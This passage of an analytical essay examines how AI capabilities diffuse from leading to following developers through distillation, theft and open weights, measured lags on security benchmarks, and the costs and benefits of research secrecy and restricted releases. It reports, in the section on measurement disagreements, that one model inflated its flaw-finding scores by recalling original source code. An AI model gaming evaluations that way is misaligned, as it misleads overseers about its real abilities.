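| Distillation | An imperfect copy of some abilities | Access to the teacher, a model to train and compute | It can cut off access, but not retrieve replies already taken |
| Deliberate release | The whole model | Only the machines to run it | No |
| Leak by someone with access | The whole model | Only the machines to run it | No, once copies spread |
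| Theft | The whole model | An attack, which may need a state's resources, and the machines to run it | Rarely, and only if it finds every copy |

Theft may give fewer people access to a model than a release does. A government that steals weights has good reason to keep them from its rivals, while a developer that posts them online makes them available to everyone. A release is therefore usually the greater concern for misuse by individuals. But a secret theft could matter just as much in a race between states to build more powerful systems, and the victim might not learn that it had lost its lead.

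One route can also lead to another. If Moonshot did distil Claude to build K3, then releasing K3's weights gave everyone part of what Anthropic had kept closed. Anthropic could not prevent this even by protecting its own weights perfectly, because Moonshot decided whether to release K3's.

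## How fast followers catch up

A follower can know exactly how a leading model works and still lack the compute to train one like it. But the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling, so a developer that can't afford to copy a model today may be able to in a year or two. How long it waits depends on how fast costs fall and how quickly it can add chips.

### Why cheaper training also helps leaders

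Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treated training as two conversions. Chips turn money into calculations, and algorithms turn calculations into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on compute, f_h gives the amount of computation that money buys, f_a gives the performance that algorithms achieve with that computation, and p is the model's performance. Chips and algorithms both improve, so the same money buys a better model every year. This has an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets each developer reach higher performance on the same budget.

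Suppose a model that can find the flaws in any program costs $100 million to train, and three developers have $100 million, $10 million and $1 million to spend. The second developer can train that model once costs have fallen tenfold, and the third can once they have fallen a hundredfold. By then, the richest can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. Every capability eventually spreads, but the richest developer keeps finding new ones first. Pilz and colleagues therefore expected dangerous capabilities to appear first among the biggest spenders and reach everyone else later.

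The wait for a hundredfold fall in cost is:

Years = log(100) / log(yearly factor by which cost falls)

| Basis | Yearly fall in cost | Years for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips alone, 2006 to 2021 | 1.4 times | 13.3 |
| Better image-recognition algorithms alone, 2012 to 2022 | 2.5 times | 5.0 |
| Those chips and algorithms together | 3.6 times | 3.6 |
| Assumed rate | 3 times | 4.2 |
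| Assumed rate | 6 times | 2.6 |
| Assumed rate | 60 times | 1.1 |

The top two rows use measurements that Pilz and colleagues cite, and the third multiplies them. The assumed rates show how much the answer depends on a number that is hard to measure for language models. As a rough check, GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing time in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. If so, the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

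Comparing a follower with a leader shows how much training compute the follower needs to repeat a result, which may fall much faster than the compute needed to achieve it first. In Epoch AI's table of models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0 in February 2025 on an index that combines many tests. Three months later, DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 142.2 with about an eighth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall a hundredfold in less than seven months. This pair is a poor basis for extrapolation, though, because DeepSeek may already have been the more efficient developer, and it could learn from models that Anthropic and OpenAI had already released.

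Followers can close the gap completely when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by training a better one. On tasks without a ceiling, leaders have tended to pull further ahead. Pilz and colleagues note that the biggest spenders have increased their spending faster than others and can keep their algorithmic discoveries secret.

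### A tenfold shortage of compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Anson Ho, who made the comparison, doubts that a developer can close such a gap through cleverness. A better method closes it only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one, because if both become twice as efficient, the gap stays the same.

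Ho accepted that a shortage of chips can encourage invention. A poorer developer has a strong reason to save compute, and can risk an untested design because it loses less if the run fails. But finding a better method also takes compute, since researchers have to check that it still works in a large model. Some methods, including the transformer design behind nearly all current language models, save proportionally more in larger training runs, which favours developers who can afford them. The big spenders have also produced new ideas themselves, including the transformer at Google and the first reasoning models at OpenAI.

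Copying also takes time. Even if a follower learned every detail of a new model on the day it came out, a training run might take three months, and the leader would use those months to improve. Ho doubted that even distillation would close a tenfold gap, though he acknowledged that a big algorithmic breakthrough could prove him wrong.

His argument is about whether followers can draw level, and it is compatible with a short lag. Suppose a follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute but learns of new methods immediately. It matches the leader's present model once its own effective compute, meaning its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, has grown tenfold:

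Lag in years = log(leader's compute / follower's compute) / log(yearly growth in follower's effective compute)

If methods become three times as efficient each year and the follower never buys another chip, the lag is 25 months. The compute behind the largest models has doubled about every six months since 2010, quadrupling each year, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite. A follower that matched that growth would increase its effective compute twelvefold a year, and its lag would be 11 months. If distillation also gave it a one-time threefold gain, the lag would fall to about six months, even if the follower never had more than a tenth of the leader's chips.

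Suppose the leader keeps each new method secret for six months. By the same arithmetic, the follower with growing compute then trails by about 14 months instead of 11, so the secrecy adds less than three months to the lead. The follower without new chips falls a further six months behind. Secrecy about methods therefore helps the leader more if followers also have trouble getting chips.

Epoch AI's table includes a follower in roughly this position, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot trained it with about an eleventh of the compute that Epoch AI speculatively estimates for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored 148.2, close to GPT-5's 150.0. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7.

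Ho thought that American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and huge new American data centres could widen the compute gap in the near term. Smuggled or rented chips could offset some of this. He thought the gap between American and Chinese developers was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but was less sure about the longer run. Leading companies may also use their best models to speed up their own research before anyone else has models as good, which would increase their lead even if the compute gap stayed the same.

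### The measured lags

Nearly all attempts to measure the lag use open-weight models as the followers, because anyone can test them and because their release makes a capability available to everyone. The results don't apply to rivals with about as much compute as the leader, who can catch up much faster. For example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both showed unusually large gains in computer security in the same month, April 2026.

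Two government bodies test models themselves. One is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. It also placed models in simulated company networks. One of these networks has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to do it.

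The other is the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined scores from many tests on a scale where 400 points means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model that scores 400 points higher solves it ten times out of eleven. CAISI then looked for the older American model with a similar score. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that CAISI had done the same with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April.

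*How far behind are open models?*, by the team that runs the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, uses results from 17 benchmarks. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a score threshold and an open model doing the same, with thresholds usually set 5% apart. On several thresholds, DeepSeek's R1 was 4.3 months behind OpenAI's o1-preview. A simpler chart, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, makes a similar comparison using a single index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The Decoder reported another estimate, by Lyptus Research, based on the length of the security tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a human.

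| Measured by | Date | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | Models small enough for a consumer graphics card | A year or less |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Combined index of capabilities | 3 months on average |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 2026 | Length of security tasks | 5.7 months |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | About 8 months |
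| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Combined index, models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 on one index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on security |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on security | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
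| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on a combined security index | 6 to 7 months |

These figures rule out a lag of several years for well-funded developers of open-weight models, but they don't agree closely enough to show whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's general index suggests that it rose slightly between 2025 and 2026, while AISI found that it shrank on security. The 17-benchmark team thought the gap was smallest when R1 appeared in January 2025 and had grown since. The Artificial Analysis chart shows the lag peaking at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3, released only a month before R1. Because a single release can change the lag by half a year, a trend based on a few releases means little.

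### Why the measurements disagree

Estimates of how far a model trails the leading models can vary widely by test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, five months behind on AISI's short security tasks and about eight months behind on CAISI's overall scale. In AISI's simulated network, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that had not been a leader in security.

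CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and two closed models from Anthropic vary greatly from test to test. Part of the difference comes from tests that are too easy to separate the models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 89.6% |
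| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| Building attacks on a browser component (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 57.2% |

The best models score close to the maximum on the mathematics and science tests, so GLM-5.2 seems to have caught up there, but it is far behind on the harder tasks. A follower may also be strong at one hard task and weak at another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best generally available American models at building the visible parts of websites. CAISI and AISI found the same model well behind on security.

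Developers can also train towards a public test, either deliberately or because its questions have spread across the web. Z.ai claimed that its model GLM-5.2 was between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's own non-public test. The 17-benchmark team found that the lag looked almost half as long on public tests as on private ones. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do because they want to appear close behind, but he thinks it would be naive to attribute their success to this, since their models are very good.

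Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found a similar problem with GLM-5.3. It planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that in about 80% of the successful attempts Irregular examined, the model had relied partly on its memory of the original code. A model that remembers the original can find a planted flaw by looking for what has changed, but this doesn't help with a program it has never seen. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so the practice inflates the scores of leaders as well as followers.

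Private tests have faults that may exaggerate the lag. OpenAI paid for one of them, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems, which may have helped its models. To keep questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores. AISI thought its tests slightly underestimated open models because it had not tried to maximize their performance.

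Another reason the 17-benchmark method produces longer lags is that it averages the delays in matching each closed-model score, not just the latest. Suppose closed models pass 40% on a test in January, 45% in April and 50% in July, and an open model then jumps from 35% to 50% in November. The lags are ten, seven and four months, an average of seven, although the open model now matches a closed model only four months old. The team chose this method so that gaps from different years would be comparable. The shortest lag is the better figure for readers who want to know how recent a closed model the best open one can match.

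The measured lag depends just as much on how close a follower must come to count as having caught up. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scored 147.3 on Epoch AI's index. In July, Alibaba released an open-weight model that scored 145.8, with an error range that mostly overlapped o3's. Kimi K2.5 beat o3's score, but only in January 2026. The lag is therefore three months if a near match counts, but nine months if the follower must at least equal o3's score.

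The nine-month gap excludes the time OpenAI had o3 before selling it. The company announced o3's results on 20 December 2024, almost four months before the release, and Kimi K2.5 was 13 months behind that announcement. As with o1, the true lead was longer than the public dates show. To judge how far ahead a laboratory's researchers are, it is best to count from when the model first works, but the release date is better for judging how long the public has between first encountering a capability and losing control over who has it. The follower's dates can mislead too. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish the weights eleven days later.

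A gap in points does not convert neatly into months. Epoch AI put the average gap in early 2026 at four months or 8 points. But it also found that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. A new release can also widen the gap in points while barely changing the gap in months. When Kimi K2.6 appeared on 20 April 2026, it was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, then OpenAI's best released model. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew to almost 8 points, but K2.6 still matched the same closed models as before.

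### What it costs to run the follower's model

Estimates of the lag in months also assume that everyone spends the same amount on running the models. Lyptus Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete security tasks that take a human 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. Lyptus also found that the length of task models could complete doubled every 5.7 months, so this improvement equals about ten months of progress. If open-weight models gained as much from a higher token limit, an attacker could make up the whole lag by spending five times as much per task.

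Attackers might well be able to afford longer runs. For tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. But longer runs don't always help. In the simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled, despite a budget of 100 million tokens.

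In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of leading models from a year or less before. For a small group like Cedar, this lag may matter more than that of the best open models, because Cedar could run such a model without renting a server or telling anyone. Small models hold less knowledge, so their benchmark results may overstate what Cedar could do with one.

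### What a backward lag cannot predict

Almost every figure in the table is a backward lag, meaning the age of the leading model that a follower's model matches. People deciding how long they have to prepare for a new capability need the forward lag, which is the time until followers match today's leading model. Nobody can measure the forward lag until followers have caught up with that model.

The two lags are equal if progress is steady, but they can differ greatly after a jump. Suppose a leader improves by one point a month, reaching 3 points in March, then jumps to 10 in April. A follower also improves by one point a month and reaches 3 points in July, so its backward lag is four months. If it continues at the same pace, it will reach 10 points the following February, ten months after the leader. If it can copy whatever caused the jump, it might get there in August. The backward lag in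 July is four months in both cases, so it doesn't show how soon the follower will reach 10 points.

AISI estimated that open models trail closed models by four to seven months, but it warned that this was "not predictive" of whether open models would repeat the jumps of April 2026. That month, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in security that AISI had ever recorded. The estimate was based on open models that matched earlier closed models, from November 2025 and February 2026.

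Z.ai released its next open model, GLM-5.3, in August. Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, which is based on 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. A difference that small could easily be chance. On this test, an open model repeated the jump in about four months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was arguing that the release was dangerous, so an independent repeat would be useful.

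Other results suggest that GLM-5.3 repeated only part of it. Epoch AI's security index puts the model six to seven months behind. If that lag is counted from August, GLM-5.3 was at the level of January or February, before the jumps. In Z.ai's own tests, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but worse than both at building attacks. Irregular had it attempt 13 realistic multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, but the company had first noticed similar progress in closed models eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2.

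An average score can also hide the point at which a follower becomes dangerous. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, which tends to rise smoothly, from capabilities, which may appear abruptly. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available marks on ExploitBench in the governments' preliminary tests but did not take full control of the browser component in any of the 41 cases, according to Tabbit's *In a scoped cyber assessment it beat GLM-5.2, but ACE was 0/41* (2026). GLM-5.3 came out only weeks after K3 and, in Anthropic's tests, built complete attacks dozens of times. The two sets of tests may have been set up differently, so some of that contrast may not be real. But a defender watching only average scores would have seen open models stay a few months behind, with little warning that their attacks were about to start succeeding.

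## Withholding research and restricting access

A laboratory can control some of the capability knowledge that reaches its followers, but not what they do with it. The table lists five ways to control what reaches them, using the four kinds of capability knowledge from the earlier example of Alder and Birch: news, ideas, know-how and trained models.

| Measure | What it holds back | What still escapes |
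|---|---|---|
| Avoiding topics that help capability research | Ideas and know-how that the laboratory never produces | Whatever others find on those topics |
| Not publishing | Ideas and know-how | What departing staff remember, and what others discover |
| Sharing only with trusted groups | Ideas and know-how, from everyone else | Whatever any member passes on |
| Releasing a model in stages | The strongest version, for a while | News, any published method and the weaker versions |
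| Offering a model without its weights | The weights and most of the know-how | News, and replies that followers can use for distillation |

### Avoiding topics

Avoiding a topic protects against leaks that secrecy can't stop, because nobody can steal or accidentally reveal an idea that doesn't exist. But it also means losing safety research. The commenter who estimated the average side effects of safety work thought that researchers who gave up 30% of their topics would lose more than 30% of their results.

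If safety researchers dropped 30% of their topics, crowding into the rest wouldn't by itself reduce their output by 30%, because the people who moved would still produce something. The loss could exceed 30% if the dropped topics were unusually productive or if other work depended on them. Suppose safety researchers produce 100 units of work a year, half of it on the topics they might drop. If the people who moved added ten units elsewhere, output would fall to 60 units.

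That could still be worthwhile. In the 2015 example, each leaked unit of capability research cancels ten units of safety research. The field might produce 100 units of safety research a year, or 60 if it avoids certain topics. If it leaks 12 units of capability research a year and ten come from those topics, avoiding them raises its net benefit from −20 units to 40. If it leaks only two units and 1.5 come from those topics, avoiding them lowers the net benefit from 80 to 55. Avoiding topics therefore makes most sense when a few of them cause large leaks.

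In its *2018 Update* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says its researchers were avoiding ideas because they hadn't worked out how those ideas might affect capabilities. This kept them out of a wide area that might contain most of the insights they needed, so MIRI let them explore it in private.

### MIRI's private research

Under its new policy, MIRI kept most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Its researchers had already tried closed rooms and retreats where everyone knew that nothing said would be shared outside, and they reported thinking more freely there. The new policy let them discuss an idea with colleagues before considering its dangers, and consider those dangers before anyone outside heard of it.

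MIRI used two comparisons to explain why it couldn't withhold only the dangerous results and publish the rest. Interval arithmetic calculates with a range instead of a single number. If a length is between 1.9 and 2.1 metres, its square is between 3.61 and 4.41. This shows how large an error could be but doesn't make ordinary calculations faster, so a safety insight of this kind would be harmless to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of systems that can, so an insight of that kind could be dangerous to publish. MIRI thought it might take five or ten years to learn which of the two an insight resembled.

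MIRI expected withholding its research to have substantial drawbacks. It would find it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism, and keeping secrets would take effort. Outside researchers would also lose the benefit of its results, though Nate Soares, its executive director, wasn't very worried about this because few of them used its work. The later MIRI released a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely someone was to waste effort rediscovering it.

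Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that its main private project had "largely failed". The project had sought a new foundation for AI that would be easier to understand and control than current methods. Soares didn't know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong, but he didn't blame secrecy. Fundraising doesn't seem to have suffered much, since MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020 and skipped its formal winter fundraiser. MIRI continued to keep most of its research private. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that it expected to put policy and public communication ahead of research.

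This case is weak evidence for or against secrecy. Outside critics might have found a flaw in the theory early and saved two years, or they might not have understood it. Outsiders also can't tell whether the unpublished results would have helped anyone build a more capable system. Some of the researchers left when the project ended, and a publication policy can't make them forget what they learned. Barnett and Scher, governance researchers at MIRI, later listed how to protect algorithmic secrets as an open research question.

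### When many groups hold the same result

Withholding a result achieves little if many other groups have it. If each of 20 groups independently has a 5% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If one group promises never to publish, the chance falls only to 62%. If only five groups have the result, the chance is 23%. This lower risk is the main argument for sharing within a small circle. Real groups read the same papers and worry about the same dangers, so their decisions are not fully independent, and the true figure for 20 groups is probably below 64%.

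The group that publishes may mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered several well-meaning groups, any of which can take a step that affects everyone. Each group estimates the step's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, the chance that at least one group takes it by mistake grows with the number of groups, just as the chance of publication does.

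The most optimistic group therefore decides for everyone, and the more groups there are, the more optimistic it is likely to be. Bostrom and his co-authors called this the unilateralist's curse. If the harm is as large as the typical error in a group's estimate (one standard deviation), a single group has a 16% chance of going ahead by mistake. With four groups, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with 20 it is 97%.

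One of their historical examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each chose to keep it secret. Then staff at an American magazine, the *Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries get the bomb, but thought it more important to open nuclear policy to public scrutiny.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed that groups discuss the decision, vote on it or let one group decide. They also suggested that a group that can't consult the others require stronger evidence before it acts, because its judgement matters only if everyone else has decided against acting. If good and bad actions are equally common, and the groups' errors are as large as the typical difference in value between actions, each of four groups should act only if it estimates the action's value at 1 or more.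 The table applies these rules to a harmful result with a value of −1 and a beneficial one with a value of 1.

| Rule for four groups | Chance that the harmful result gets out | Chance that the beneficial result gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own judgement | 50% | Over 99% |
| One chosen group decides | 16% | 84% |
| Each requires an estimate of at least 1 | 9% | 94% |
| At least three must approve | 1% | 88% |

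In this example, stricter rules block far more harmful results than beneficial ones. Voting works best against harm, but the groups have to find one another, and describing a dangerous result to all the voters may leak it. Small professions can coordinate in this way. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different sources, and the pause held until scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

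*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse depends on how independent actors reason, and that people are wrong to think it affects any group of them. Bostrom and his co-authors agreed that sufficiently rational groups could avoid it, even without communicating, but doubted that real people could do the necessary calculations.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises the original paper's concession that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to them. The original paper replies that people may remember the successes better than the failures. It also suggests that past societies suppressed independent action so strongly that the curse may have brought them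 closer to the right amount of it. Modern science rewards being first, so it may need more restraint. Another reason for caution is that a laboratory can publish a withheld result later but can't withdraw a published one.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 and released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It released versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, the delays gave the company time to study the risks of smaller models before deciding about larger ones.

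While OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, it worked with outside researchers to study how the model could be misused. *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes Cornell University research in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, trained the model to write propaganda for four extreme ideologies. In a later survey, people gave the largest version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. *GPT-2 1.5B release* says this small difference made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest version.

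The research was less successful at producing a defence. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the text generated by the largest model, which the company thought was too low to rely on the detector alone. If one article in a hundred were synthetic and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of genuine articles, it would raise about five false alarms for every synthetic article it caught.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Connor Leahy announced that he had replicated the model and would release it in defiance of OpenAI. But by August nobody had publicly released a model of the largest size, and several other developers, including Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, were holding back large models of their own. For those six months, the unilateralist's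 curse didn't take effect.

Then two master's students at Brown University released a copy of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) says that neither student had worked on language models before. Training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided the compute. OpenAI hadn't explained exactly how it cleaned its training data, and the students tried several times to contact its researchers without success. They rebuilt the data set from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and their model performed about as well as the original on most of the data sets they tested it on.

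Much of the students' code came from Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington. Grover's creators had also withheld their largest models, but their published code and settings provided much of the knowledge needed to copy GPT-2. The students reasoned that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to detect synthetic text. They acted for what they saw as the common good, as the groups in Bostrom's model do.

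OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 held back the largest model for nine months, mainly from people without $50,000 of compute or a few months to spare. The idea behind it was public from the start, and by August 2019 NVIDIA had trained a similar model more than five times as large. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but this doesn't show that the delay prevented any, since the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing. The cost of training has since fallen too. In *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reported on software that could retrain the smallest version at that speed and price.

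A staged release can also end before the developer is ready. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted machines before it released the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. It also says that serious research on a system's effects on society generally takes weeks, months or years.

### The restricted releases of 2026

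OpenAI had delayed releasing GPT-2 to find out whether it was dangerous, but in 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it already believed the model was. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) explained on 7 April that Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners so that the software industry could prepare. The partners could use it to find flaws in important software before attackers had anything as good.

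By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said progress now depended on how fast people could verify, report and repair them.

Repairs were much slower. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported that by the same date Anthropic had told the maintainers of 281 open-source projects about 1,596 flaws, of which only 97 had confirmed repairs. At that pace, repairing them all would take about two years. Maintainers can probably repair flaws faster than this early pace suggests, because some had only just received the reports, and the 97 may leave out repairs that partners made to their own products. A well-staffed security team like Mozilla's can work much faster.

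The delay was useful only until attackers could get a comparable model elsewhere. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 suggest this may have taken only about four months. A company can repair its own browser in that time, but hundreds of volunteer projects may not be able to fix their software.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each has to meet security requirements. More partners can repair more software, but each also gives intruders another way to reach the model. If each organisation had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an intruder in, the chance of at least one intrusion would rise from 5% with 50 partners to 18% with 200. An intruder who took over a partner's account could use the model but couldn't copy its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off access.

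OpenAI restricted particular abilities instead of the whole model. In September 2026 it began a wider release of a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced requests about computer security. Only a small group of testers was to get the model's full computer security abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The wider release lets ordinary customers benefit from the model, but it also gives developers trying to catch up far more replies to copy. Distillation may pass on some skill at computer security even if few of those replies concern it. It is too early to judge what the testers have achieved with Astra.

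Neither company could hold back the news that such models were possible. But OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, probably learned little from the announcement of Mythos Preview, since its own GPT-5.5 made a similar advance the same month.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can find mistakes that insiders miss. Suppose a safety method has a fatal flaw, and each person who studies it has a 10% chance of noticing. Three colleagues would have a 27% chance of finding it between them, while 30 outside readers would have a 96% chance. The chance that a secret leaks grows in the same way with the number of people who know it. Wartime patent secrecy in the United States did a related kind of harm by delaying inventions that would have built on the secret ones.

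Publication can help defenders more than attackers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe proposed a way to judge when it does. Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't use it. Defenders gain a lot if it helps them find an effective solution that can spread easily. Computer security researchers traditionally disclose flaws because a software update can often fix them everywhere. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers shouldn't assume the same is true of their field.

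Prompt disclosure is usually justified because it lets defenders fix a flaw, but no update could make readers immune to convincing propaganda from GPT-2, and OpenAI's detector wasn't accurate enough to protect them. The problem may be worse in biology. Barnett and Scher think biological weapons are much easier to develop than to defend against, so publishing a dangerous method could help attackers for years. Even in software, Project Glasswing found flaws faster than maintainers could repair them, which weakens the case for prompt disclosure there too.

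In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom judged that greater openness would mostly benefit society in the short term. In the long term, he thought openness about safety methods and goals would probably be good. He was more worried about openness in source code, science, and possibly capabilities, because it could bring competitors closer together. For example, if a safety method takes six months to apply, a developer with a nine-month lead can use it and stay ahead. If openness cuts the lead to three months, the developer would fall behind by using the method.

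A long lead is also dangerous because it may leave a few people with great power and nobody able to check them. Bostrom saw this danger as a reason for openness, which makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Kembery cites a similar warning that too much regulation could let some actors impose their values on everyone else. The restricted releases of 2026 already let private companies decide whose software would be tested first. The companies could reduce this problem without releasing weights by publishing their access criteria and reserving places for independent researchers and small software projects.

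## Whether safety can keep ahead of spreading capabilities

Withholding research gains time, but the deadline for safety work depends on the danger. Developers need working methods to prevent a loss of control before the leader builds a system that requires them. Society needs defences against misuse before followers gain the capability, so it has extra time equal to their lag behind the leader.

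### Two deadlines

Suppose the leader builds a dangerous system and keeps it away from people who would misuse it. Safety work then has to meet two conditions:

Date control methods are ready < leader's date

Date defences are ready < leader's date + lag

If the leader releases the weights on the first day, the lag is zero and the two deadlines are the same. Otherwise, as AISI points out, the lag gives defenders time to prepare with the best closed models before others get similar models without the safeguards.

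A disclosure can change both the lag and the date when the defences are ready. If it shortens the lag by x months and brings the defences forward by y months, then:

New margin = old margin + y − x

The margin grows only if y is greater than x. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory Alder now has its model for finding software flaws, and followers are six months behind. Without help, defenders need eight months to find and repair the most important flaws.

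| What Alder discloses | Followers have the capability | Defences are ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 6 | Month 8 | 2 months late |
| The training method, to everyone | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3 months late |
| The kinds of flaw the model finds, to everyone | Month 5 | Month 4 | 1 month early |
| Use of the model, to software maintainers only | Month 6 | Month 5 | 1 month early |

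Publishing the method saves defenders two months but saves followers three months, so it leaves defenders worse off. If defenders had needed only two months to begin with, they would have finished first in every row, and Alder could have published the method for its other benefits.

Nobody knows the lag precisely, so a one-month margin is thin. If the lag is equally likely to be four months or eight, the average is still six, but the defences in the last two rows have only a 50% chance of being ready in time.

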